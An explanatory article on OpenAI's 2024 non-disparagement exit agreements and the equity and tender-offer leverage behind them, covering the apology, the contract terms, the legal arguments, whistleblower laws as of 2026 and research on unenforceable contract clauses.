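# Non-disparagement agreements, forfeited equity and the testimony of AI company employees

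## Employee equity, exit agreements and the events at OpenAI in May 2024

A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company. Employers usually ask for one when somebody leaves, often in exchange for severance pay, and it can cover true statements and publicly available facts. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign one on unusual terms, under which those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Within a week OpenAI apologised, dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and began telling former employees that they were free to speak.

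Outsiders can test an AI product once it is on sale, but to learn how the company decided it was safe to sell, they depend heavily on what current and former employees tell them. So the affair raised the questions of whether agreements like these silence critics who are right, and whether criticism is more credible when the critic gives up money to make it. An apology could not settle these questions, which depend on details of pay and contract.

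### How private AI companies pay their staff

Equity is a share in the ownership of a company, or something designed to work like one. Young technology companies pay employees with it because they have good prospects but little cash, and it gives those employees a reason to stay. Business Insider explained in its coverage of the affair that tech employees accept relatively low starting salaries in return for equity that could be worth millions if the company succeeds, and that this equity often makes up most of their pay.

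In 2024, OpenAI was a for-profit business controlled by a nonprofit, and it granted staff "units" instead of ordinary shares. Each unit gave its holder a claim on future profits but no vote.

An equity grant *vests*, meaning that the employee comes to own it gradually, on a schedule set in the contract. An engineer whose 4,000 units vest evenly over four years, and who resigns after two and a half, has 2,500 vested units, which she expects to keep, and 1,500 unvested ones, which she loses. Losing unvested units is normal. OpenAI (2024) told leavers in its departure letter that vesting stopped on their last day of work, and hardly anyone in the industry would object to that. But employees regard vested equity as pay they have already received, and taking it back is close to reclaiming last year's salary.

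The word *forfeiture* can mean that the company took the equity, that the owner lost it because of timing, or that the owner gave it up on purpose. The word alone doesn't show which happened.

Even employees who keep their units may be unable to sell them. A Google employee can sell vested shares on any trading day, but a private company's equity has no public market, and years may pass before a holder can sell. Large private companies therefore arrange *tender offers*, organised sales in which holders turn equity into cash. In February 2024 a tender offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The company decides when such a sale happens and, under OpenAI's documents, who may take part. This gives it power over former employees even if it never cancels their units, because it can exclude them from every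 sale and leave them unable to turn their equity into cash.

A long-serving OpenAI employee's vested units could be worth millions of dollars in 2024. By May 2026, Newsday (2026) reported, the company's valuation had reached $852 billion, about ten times the figure from the February 2024 sale. An individual holding may not have grown tenfold, since new investment dilutes existing holders, but employees deciding whether to sign an exit agreement in early 2024 probably had more money at stake than it seemed at the time.

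### Criticism and secrets

Much of the coverage used "NDA" for everything in OpenAI's exit papers, which blurs the important distinction between confidentiality and non-disparagement. A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), is a promise not to reveal non-public information, but it still allows the signer to express opinions and criticism. A non-disparagement agreement restricts that criticism, wherever the facts behind it come from.

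Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements restrict different things. A former employee who tells a friend that the company's next model finished training last week and is superb has broken a promise of confidentiality, even though she praised the company. If she writes that the safety policy published on the company's website is far too weak, she reveals nothing but breaks a promise not to disparage.

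OpenAI put both promises into the same document, several paragraphs apart, along with a duty to keep the terms of the document itself secret.

Confidentiality is easy to defend, because AI companies have trade secrets and some of what their staff know, such as how to get round a model's safeguards, could help someone do harm. The case for non-disparagement is weaker. Defamation law already deals with false statements that damage a reputation, so a non-disparagement clause mostly adds control over opinions and true statements. Still, a company that pays someone on the way out may reasonably want a quiet parting, and people who leave angry are not always fair.

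Some non-disparagement clauses are *mutual*, meaning that the company also promises not to disparage the employee. OpenAI's standard clause bound only the employee. It was part of a *general release*, a document in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer, such as claims of discrimination or breach of contract. Employers routinely ask for general releases and normally offer something new in return, such as severance pay. OpenAI instead offered to let departing employees keep equity units that had already vested. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

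### From the departures to the apology

Trust in OpenAI was already low by the spring of 2024. In November 2023 its board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying little more than that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and most of the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, had taken part in the dismissal and then publicly said he regretted it.

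On Monday 13 May 2024, OpenAI presented a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned the same week. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Sutskever's farewell was warm. Leike at first said only "I resigned", but on Friday he explained that he feared the company had moved away from a culture focused on safety. The same day, Fortune (2024) relayed a report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research.

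Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her own departure the following week. In her note, she warned that technology companies can divide, and so weaken, the people who try to hold them to account. Fortune (2024), reporting on the departures, noted that dozens of OpenAI employees were still working on safety, and asked whether they shared their former colleagues' worries and, if so, whether they felt able to speak.

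Most former employees were saying nothing. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) offered a reason in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. She had seen the exit agreement, which barred signatories from criticising OpenAI for life and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign and had said publicly that this cost him a great deal.

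After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign an exit agreement. Piper's sources understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

A threat that nearly everyone takes seriously can work without being carried out. OpenAI may well never have cancelled any equity, and no known case shows otherwise, but an employee reading the exit papers in 2023 could not have known what the company would promise in May 2024. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had left a little over a year before, wrote on 24 May that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", as Fortune (2024) reported. Hilton kept his equity, but OpenAI had obtained his signature and his silence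 about having signed.

Altman apologised in a post on X on Saturday 18 May. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed any back and would not do so over an unsigned agreement. He conceded that earlier exit documents had contained a provision on "potential equity cancellation" and said it should never have been there. He said he had not known what was happening but should have, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company. According to Altman, a team had been correcting the standard paperwork for about a month, and any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him.

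A former employee who had signed an exit agreement in 2022 now had Altman's word that her equity was safe. She was still bound for life not to criticise OpenAI, however, unless she asked him to release her.

### The reversal and its exceptions

On Wednesday 22 May, Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap took questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg, which cited a person familiar with the exchange. The same day, Vox published Piper's second report, this time with the documents (AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) reproduces the opening). The hundreds of pages she reviewed included short deadlines, warnings about equity and the signatures of several executives.

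That evening, OpenAI announced in a statement to Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork and releasing former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It added that it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". On Thursday 23 May, it wrote to former staff that, whether or not they had signed, "OpenAI has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

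In six days, OpenAI had conceded that the provision existed, that it was wrong, and that people already bound by the non-disparagement promise should be released from it. The company maintained throughout that it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

The most important gap in the release may be its exception for mutual clauses. OpenAI could have waived its own protection under these clauses, but it chose not to, since it would have remained bound while the former employees were free. Its statement gave no figure for how many people this excluded. People with enough standing to negotiate their own exit terms are the most likely to have a mutual clause, and they tend to be senior. If that was true at OpenAI, the exception left some of the people with the most to disclose still bound.

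It was also unclear who had received the message. Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. A week later, on 30 May, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post about how former staff could show whether they were free to speak, put the number of people under such agreements in the hundreds, said the emails had gone to "some" of them, and noted that few had publicly confirmed a release. This is weak evidence that OpenAI left anyone out on purpose, because many people who are free to criticise a former employer don't want to, or never think to announce that they could. But the original agreements barred signatories from mentioning them, so anyone still bound by one could not easily say so.

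OpenAI had promised not to cancel units, but it had made no equally firm promise to let every holder sell them in tender offers. Its spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that the company did not expect this to change. This was only an expectation about people who join a competitor, and it did not cover whether former employees could criticise OpenAI and still sell.

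### What the executives knew

Altman apologized partly by saying he had not known about the provision, and Kwon gave a similar explanation in a message to staff that also leaked to Vox. Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019. He wrote that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the fact that it took so long "is on me".

Altman signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, of the holding company that handles OpenAI employees' equity. Vox published the documents, and Business Insider and Gizmodo both reported the difficulty they made for Altman's account. They gave the company power to cancel the vested units of former employees who did not sign a release, and to decide who could sell in a tender offer. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge and did not get a direct answer. Lightcap signed the secret exit agreement.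 The separation letter that OpenAI sent to at least one departing employee in 2024 carries the names of Kwon, as general counsel, and Diane Yoon, who ran the company's personnel department. Under the letter, the employee had to sign a release to keep vested units.

The evidence is not equally strong against each of them. Altman's signature proves that he approved the company's power to cancel vested equity thirteen months before he apologised for it. It doesn't prove that he read the clause, since chief executives sign long documents prepared by lawyers, or that he knew what the personnel department was telling departing employees. His statement could be true if "this was happening" referred only to what those employees were told, and not to the text of the clause. This charitable reading is harder to accept because the clause was not boilerplate. It affected the main part of his employees'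 pay in a way that shocked people in the industry as soon as they heard of it, and somebody had to decide to include it.

Kwon's position is harder to defend, because he was the company's senior lawyer and the separation letter is short and states the condition in one plain sentence. He wrote to staff, though, that the team had *caught* the provision, and someone can know a form's wording for years before seeing it as a problem. The timing is still awkward, because Vox's documents included exit papers with the old terms, signed by Lightcap and dated 29 April 2024, by which time the correction was probably under way on the executives' own account. Although rewriting a contract takes time, OpenAI could have told departing employees to disregard the threat in a single email, which it sent only after the press had the story.

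In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and one of them, the researcher Todor Markov, attached a declaration. He stated that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the agreements and his involvement in them (Fortune, 2025). According to Futurism, the charge rested on Altman's statement at an all-hands meeting that he had not known of the clause, and on papers with his signature that Vox published afterwards. The meeting was very likely the one on 22 May. Markov by then worked at Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution. A larger limitation is that he seems to have inferred what Altman knew from the same signatures as everyone else, although his declaration is good evidence of what Altman told the staff. The court refused to accept the brief because it contained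 factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues then at hand, and it made no finding on whether Altman had lied.

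## What the OpenAI exit papers threatened, and how

What Altman knew remains unsettled, but the text of the papers is public and shows that an employee's equity was at risk from the day she joined. The condition on her equity appears in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the holding company contract that Altman signed. Under its standard terms, a quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three. An employee who left had 60 days to sign a general release. If she didn't sign in time, she lost all her units, including vested ones, as of the day she left, and had to return any payments she had received on them since then.

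The contract described the release as one of "claims against the Company and the other Members" over matters up to her departure. That wording covers past events, not a lifelong promise never to criticise the company. But the contract also required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". It protected a few of her rights, such as those over anything the company did after she left, but did not limit the new duties that the release could impose. OpenAI could therefore write the release when she was leaving and had the most to lose. According to *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, an online discussion of the legal options, a single line in the employment contract was the only warning staff got.

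### What the leaver had to sign

OpenAI repeated the 60-day condition in the separation letter, among routine notices about final pay, health insurance, expense reports and returning her laptop.

The release has 25 numbered paragraphs. In much of it, the employee gave up claims for discrimination, unpaid wages, wrongful dismissal, defamation and retaliation against whistleblowers, whether or not she knew she had them. In paragraph 14, she also promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party. This promise had no end date and no exception for true statements, and it also protected the company's directors, employees and investors. Paragraph 10 required her to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and she was liable if a family member disclosed them.

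Paragraph 14 covered only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", so it might not have covered a dry technical criticism. But she would have had to guess how an arbitrator would interpret that wording. The release sent disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco instead of a jury, and it required the loser to pay the winner's legal fees.

An employee who signed could also still talk about sexual harassment and give information to government agencies, though she waived any money an agency's case might win for her. She could therefore report OpenAI to a regulator if she thought it was breaking the law. If she thought it was doing something reckless but lawful, a regulator would have had little reason to act, and she had promised not to tell the people she most needed to persuade.

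Paragraph 14 also included a promise not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors, and readers disagreed about what this covered. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* at first treated it as a ban on anything that might hurt the business. Hilton, the former OpenAI researcher, replied that it was meant to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. His reading fits the text better, because the paragraph lists particular relationships and does not mention the company's value. Even so, a former employee who cited safety concerns to talk a job candidate out of joining OpenAI could reasonably have worried about breaking the promise.

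### Seven days to decide

The contract gave the employee 60 days to sign a release, but under paragraph 24 the release became void unless she signed it within seven. She did not lose any units just by missing the seven-day deadline, but she then needed OpenAI to send the document again, or to accept a release her own lawyer had drafted, before day 60. The shorter deadline probably worked mostly by alarming people and leaving them little time to find a lawyer.

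Vox found the seven-day limit in two cases. When one employee asked for another week to study the papers, an OpenAI representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". A second employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

In *OpenAI Fallout*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) described a conversation with someone who writes employment agreements for a living and had contacted him to argue that OpenAI's conduct was mostly standard. Even this person thought the seven-day deadline was highly unusual and said 21 days was more typical for an expiring offer. The opinion is anonymous and second-hand, but it comes from someone inclined to defend the company. Mowshowitz added that OpenAI always extended the deadline when employees challenged it. Departing employees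 had no easy way to find that out, because most of those who left before them had promised secrecy.

### Equity without a buyer

One employee declined to sign the first agreement and sought legal advice. Vox reported that OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his units and instead warned in new papers that people who did not sign "will not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale that the company arranged. In addition to signing, sellers had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", according to exit paperwork quoted in CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024).

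This could do a lot of damage because a holder had few other options for her units. Under the 2023 contract, she could not transfer them to anyone without OpenAI's consent, which ruled out a private buyer. A former employee who had moved to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote in the discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries* that OpenAI had not allowed donations of units or gifts to a colleague. A holder also could not count on income while she waited, because OpenAI warned on the contract's first page that it might never make a profit and was free to reinvest all its cash.

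That left tender offers, in which OpenAI chose the sellers and set the price and the number of units they could sell. A holder permanently excluded from them would have had equity she could not sell or give away. As Vox pointed out, OpenAI could still have truthfully said that it had never clawed back anyone's vested equity.

Even a temporary exclusion from OpenAI's equity sales could hurt former employees. By June 2024 the company had held three rounds of sales, in mid-2021, in the spring of 2023 and in the following winter, so someone who missed the first waited almost two years for the next. CNBC reported that in at least two rounds, former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Under that limit, a former employee with $6 million in units needed three rounds to sell them all and had to stay eligible throughout, so she could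 easily depend on the company for longer than she had worked there.

OpenAI told CNBC that all "eligible" current and former employees had been able to sell equity at the same price, whatever they had signed when they left. If so, the company never carried out its threat of exclusion, although a lot depends on who counted as eligible. Later that month OpenAI gave former staff the same sales limit as current staff, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Later sales indicate what exclusion would have cost. About 400 current and former employees were due to sell up to $10 million each in December 2024, according to Goldman's *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge* (2024). In October 2025 more than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of equity in a day, or close to $11 million each, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle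 East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*.

### Forced sales and dismissals

Staff also worried about a term that let OpenAI buy back a former employee's units whenever it liked, at "Fair Market Value". Former employees told CNBC that with each grant they had sent the US tax authority a form putting its fair market value at $0, and they had asked whether OpenAI could now take the units for nothing. The fear was probably exaggerated. A value declared on the day of a grant is poor evidence of what the units are worth years later, after investors have paid for them, and OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0. But even a forced sale at a fair price would have cut the holder off from all later growth in the units' value, which was enormous.

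The company could also reduce a person's holding to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion" of OpenAI. Apart from some technical grounds, OpenAI needed either "Cause", which usually means serious misconduct, or a good-faith finding that keeping the person as a full member would be "materially adverse" to the company. A prominent critic might well fit the second description, and OpenAI would have made the finding itself. Dismissal alone was not enough, although Vox described the power as covering any employee whom the company dismissed.

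It is less clear that OpenAI could have used this power on someone who had already resigned. The power applied to members the company had removed, and in the separation letter OpenAI treated the departing employee as having already withdrawn. Current employees who were thinking of speaking out, and might lose their jobs for it, probably had the most reason to fear it.

Powers like these are not rare. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies "generally leave themselves a lot of discretion" over repurchases of their equity. Some of that discretion is reasonable. OpenAI said it excluded people who had joined competitors from the main tender offers because it had to share confidential financial information with every participant. That reason does not apply to a former employee who has joined a university and refuses to promise silence.

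### Old pay for a new promise

A contractual promise normally binds a person only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call *consideration*. In an ordinary severance deal, the consideration is the severance pay. Suppose an employer offers a departing manager $60,000 to release her claims and say nothing bad about the company. If she refuses, she still leaves with her salary paid and her vested shares intact, as she would have without the offer. She can decide whether $60,000 is enough for what she would give up.

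In return for signing OpenAI's release, a departing employee would "retain all equity Units, if any, vested" by her last day. Paragraph 2 confirmed that she would get no other money. Signing therefore let her keep the equity she already had, but she gave up her legal claims and her freedom to criticise the company. If she refused, she could expect to end up with much less.

OpenAI could answer that the employee had agreed on joining that she would keep her units only if she signed a release, so the exit papers took away nothing the company had promised her. This is a reasonable defence of asking for a release of claims, but a much weaker defence of the non-disparagement promise, because she had not seen that term when she took the job. An engineer choosing between OpenAI and Google in 2021 could not have asked for higher pay to make up for it. *Call for Attorneys* makes a similar objection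 from general contract law, which does not usually let one side impose new terms on the other without giving something in return. However, its analysis relied on press reports of the contracts, and a court might have disagreed.

The arrangement also let OpenAI ask every departing employee for silence, because asking cost it nothing. An employer that pays for silence has to decide whether each person's silence is worth the money, and for most junior engineers it isn't. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's agreements. Paying 500 people $60,000 each would have cost $30 million.

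### The choice for someone with $2 million

Suppose a departing employee with $2 million in vested units is deciding whether to sign the exit papers. The figures that follow are invented, because no one has published data on what departing employees believed, but they show which beliefs matter most to the decision.

If she refuses, OpenAI may cancel her units, in which case she loses the full $2 million. If it does not, it may still exclude her from sales. Suppose she thinks that an excluded holder has a one in four chance of ever selling at today's value, perhaps because the company goes public. Excluded units are then worth $500,000 to her, and exclusion costs her 75% of what she holds. With *p* for the chance of cancellation and *q* for the chance of exclusion if there is no cancellation, her expected loss from refusing is:

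$2 million × [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × 0.75]

| Believed chance of cancellation (*p*) | Believed chance of exclusion (*q*) | Expected cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $1,375,000 |
| 10% | 50% | $875,000 |
| 0% | 50% | $750,000 |
| 10% | 0% | $200,000 |
| 1% | 5% | $94,250 |

Suppose she thinks cancellation is 10% likely and exclusion 50% likely, which makes refusal cost $875,000. A promise from OpenAI never to cancel vested units would lower that only to $750,000, while a promise to let her into every sale, with the cancellation threat left in place, would lower it to $200,000. This is why Mowshowitz called control over tender offers the company's "ace in the hole", and why former employees kept asking about sales after OpenAI had promised not to cancel anything.

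Beliefs about whether OpenAI would take back equity or block its sale varied a lot. The former employee at METR had signed the release and was "pretty sure it never occurred to me" that OpenAI could do either. The threat has no effect on someone who never considers those possibilities. Someone who had just received an email about an impact on her equity would have thought both much more likely.

Signing was also risky. Under paragraph 11, an employee who broke the agreement was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit, and OpenAI could also recover her equity and its legal fees. Suppose our leaver signs, later publishes a harsh criticism, and faces a 2% chance that OpenAI brings a case and wins. If she would then lose her $2 million in units, $5 million in damages and $500,000 in fees, her expected loss is 2% of $7.5 million, or $150,000. With damages of $30 million,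 it is $650,000.

She cannot pay $30 million. If everything she owns is worth $3 million, that is the most she can lose, and her expected loss is only $60,000. But most people would pay far more than $60,000 to avoid a one in fifty chance of bankruptcy. Selling her units after she signs would not remove the risk, because she would still be liable for damages.

On the first of these estimates, signing and then speaking out had an expected cost of $150,000, compared with $875,000 for refusing. An employee who intended to criticise OpenAI could therefore have had a financial reason to sign first, if she was willing to make a promise she meant to break. Signing and keeping quiet cost her no money. Turning the papers down made financial sense only if she valued her freedom to criticise at more than the whole cost of refusing. Even under the mildest beliefs in the table, that cost was $94,250,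 and she might not yet have had any plan to criticise the company.

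## Why a clause can silence people even if no court would enforce it

The 2% in that last calculation was the departing employee's own estimate of the chance that OpenAI would sue and win. A contract lawyer might have put it lower, in which case she was safer than she felt. A clause's wording, the part a court would uphold and the consequences the signer fears can differ greatly, and she can base her decision to speak only on the consequences she fears.

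Suppose a lawyer assures a former OpenAI employee that the company would lose if it sued her. She still thinks there is a 5% chance that it would sue, and her defence would cost $200,000 before she recovered any of it, so her expected cost is $10,000. That is small compared with $2 million in equity, but it may be enough to keep her quiet, because almost all the benefit of publishing a warning about an AI company goes to other people. Conversely, a clause that any court would uphold has no effect on someone who has forgotten signing it.

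### The legal case against OpenAI's terms

The best-known objection is that the agreement lacked consideration, since OpenAI offered only units that the employee had already earned. OpenAI would probably answer that she had agreed from the start to sign a release to keep them.

A California case gives that answer some support. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), an employee had taken part of his pay in restricted shares and resigned before they vested. The state's supreme court held that he had lost no wages because staying was one of the conditions for earning the shares. OpenAI could argue that signing a release was a similar condition. But Schachter knew what he had to do when he accepted the shares, while OpenAI's staff had not seen the non-disparagement promise when they took the job.

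When a contract lets one side fill in a term later, courts generally expect that side to act in good faith. Delaware law, which governs many American holding companies, lets the members of such a company waive most of the duties they owe each other, but not the duty of good faith. A court could find that OpenAI read the word "release" too broadly when it added a promise never to criticise its investors.

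California courts can also refuse to enforce a term that is *unconscionable*, meaning unfair both in how the deal was made and in what it contains. An employee could cite the seven-day deadline and the emails about equity as evidence of the first kind of unfairness, and a one-sided promise with no end date as evidence of the second. OpenAI could reply that its staff were highly paid and could afford lawyers, and that it gave more time to those who pushed for it. The deadline itself was probably legal in most cases, because California requires at least five business days for a departing employee to consult a lawyer, and seven calendar days usually include five business days. But federal law requires 21 days when a worker aged 40 or over gives up claims of age discrimination.

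In *McLaren Macomb*, in February 2023, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer had broken federal labour law merely by offering ordinary staff a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, whether or not it enforced them. But the ruling did not protect managers, who included many of the people whose views on OpenAI would have mattered most.

These are good arguments, but no court is known to have ruled on any of them, because OpenAI dropped the clause within days of the first press report. A judge might well have struck out the non-disparagement paragraph and left the rest of the release standing. But the paragraph might never have reached a judge, because the release sent disputes to private arbitration. California has a law that lets people sued over statements on public issues ask a court to dismiss the case early and make the other side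 pay their legal fees. That law generally does not apply in private arbitration.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had sent a seven-page letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US regulator of financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had no exception for reports to the SEC, required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff waive the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers. They asked the SEC to inspect all OpenAI agreements with confidentiality terms, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and present staff that they could report violations. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit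 papers.

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to prevent such contact, or threatening to enforce one, breaks the rule. The SEC has read the rule broadly. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that threatened discipline for staff who discussed internal investigations without permission. The SEC knew of no case in which the form had stopped anyone from contacting it, but treated the wording as harmful in itself. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private company, $225,000 over separation agreements that let employees report to agencies but made them give up any reward for doing so.

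Monolith's agreements closely resemble the OpenAI release that Vox published. That release let signers give information to government agencies but made them waive money from the agencies' cases. It therefore weakens the claim in the letter that OpenAI barred reports altogether, but supports the complaint about rewards. The letter also covered other OpenAI agreements, whose wording may have been worse. There appears to have been no public ruling on the letter.

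Even a complete victory would have done little for most safety critics, because the SEC polices what companies tell investors. An engineer who believes that OpenAI lied to investors about its safety testing could report that to the SEC, but the agency probably has no role if OpenAI tested honestly and released a dangerous model anyway.

### What the law protects in December 2026

Several laws limit what a company can make its employees promise. They differ in the subjects they cover and in whom the employee may tell.

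| Law | Subject of the disclosure | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Possible breaches of securities law | SEC staff |
| California SB 331 | Unlawful acts in the workplace | Anyone |
| California SB 53 | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or breaches of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill, not in force) | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses, serious dangers to the public | Regulators, Congress, people in the company |
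| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety, environmental damage, cover-ups | Employer and regulators; others, including the press, on stricter conditions |

SB 331, in force since 2022, is the only American law in the table that deals directly with non-disparagement clauses in exit papers. An employer cannot use one to stop a departing employee from talking about harassment, discrimination or other conduct she reasonably believes is unlawful. It doesn't matter whom she tells. But the law protects her only when she talks about such conduct, and there are still few laws about how to build an AI system.

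SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was written for AI companies and protects some reports about lawful conduct. A developer of the most advanced models may not make a contract that prevents certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will lead to outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It does not cover an engineer on a product team who notices the same danger, or a report to a journalist. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports.

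Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill, introduced in May 2025, would also cover contractors and former employees. It would prevent companies from using employment contracts to waive its protections or to force disputes over them into arbitration. But it too would protect only reports made to officials or people inside the company.

British law protects workers more broadly. A worker can disclose a danger to anyone's health or safety even if nobody has broken a law, and a contract term is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. She can sometimes go to the press, for example if she has already told her employer the same thing, but she must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and act reasonably overall. She must disclose information that tends to show the danger, so an opinion with no facts behind it does not qualify.

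A former safety employee of a California AI laboratory might write a post saying that the company's published safety policy is far too weak because it lets executives overrule the safety team before a release. A non-disparagement clause would cover the whole post, even though everything in it comes from the company's website. She hasn't contacted the SEC or alleged that the company misled investors. SB 331 does not protect her because she has not described an unlawful act. SB 53 does not protect her because her readers are the general public and a weak procedure is not yet a specific danger. The federal bill would not protect her either. In Britain she could argue that the policy endangers people, but a tribunal might well decide that she had given an opinion about a public document and disclosed no information.

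If she had instead seen test results showing that a model the company was about to release could help a novice make a deadly pathogen, SB 53 would let her take the results to the attorney general whatever she had signed. The laws do most for an insider who takes secret evidence of something grave to an official, and much less for an expert who wants to explain in public why she finds a lawful decision reckless, although voters and legislators might learn the most from that kind of criticism.

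### What research on unenforceable terms has found

The best evidence on void clauses comes from *non-compete clauses*, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor after leaving. California and a few other states have long refused to enforce nearly all of them, but employers there still use them.

In 2014, Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed about 11,500 people in the US labour force. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, their 2020 paper on the results, compares workers who had signed non-competes with workers who hadn't, both in states that enforce the clauses and in states that don't, such as California. Signers changed jobs less in both groups of states, and those who did move were more likely to avoid competitors. Signers searched for jobs and received offers at about the same rate as other workers, but even where the clauses were void,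 they often gave the non-compete as an important reason for turning a competitor down. Their beliefs about the chance of a lawsuit predicted these refusals better than their state's law did.

The survey cannot fully establish cause, because employers that use non-competes may differ from those that don't. They may pay better, for example, which would also keep people in their jobs. But higher pay does not explain why workers said the clause itself had made them refuse an offer.

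A randomised experiment avoids the problem of comparing different employers. In *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (2019), Meirav Furth-Matzkin presented people with hypothetical disputes between tenants and landlords under Massachusetts law. Those randomly assigned to see a lease with an unenforceable term were much more likely to accept costs that the law placed on the landlord, though people may fight harder over real money.

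Telling workers that a clause is unenforceable weakens its effect but doesn't eliminate it. In a later article, *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr found that workers tended to believe their non-competes were enforceable even when they were void. Telling some of these workers what the law was changed their beliefs and what they said they would do. But many of them still counted the void clause as a factor in whether to take a new job. Some may have felt bound by their word, and others may have expected a costly dispute even if they would win it.

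Starr, Prescott and Bishara reported in 2021 that only about 10% of employees with non-competes had negotiated over them, and that about a third first saw the clause after accepting the job. OpenAI presented its non-disparagement clause even later, when employees were already leaving.

If a void non-compete can make people turn down higher pay, a void non-disparagement clause can plausibly make them drop a blog post criticizing an AI company. AI researchers can more easily afford legal advice than most of the workers in the survey, which should weaken the effect. But critics have less to gain from ignoring a void clause, since they usually get nothing for speaking out, whereas a worker who ignores a void non-compete gets a better job.

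Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Starr studied reviews that workers posted on the employer-rating site Glassdoor before and after California, Illinois and New Jersey restricted confidentiality agreements that hide unlawful conduct at work. Negative reviews became more common in those states relative to others. The restrictions seem to have freed some workers to speak, although the considerable publicity about harassment at the time may have encouraged people by itself.

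### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

In the autumn of 2026 a similar dispute broke out at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, over a clause with no reported link to equity. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many staff had agreed to the clause as a condition of being hired. That puts Google in a better legal position than OpenAI in one respect. An employee who signs on joining gets a job in return, so the objection that the company offered nothing new mostly doesn't apply.

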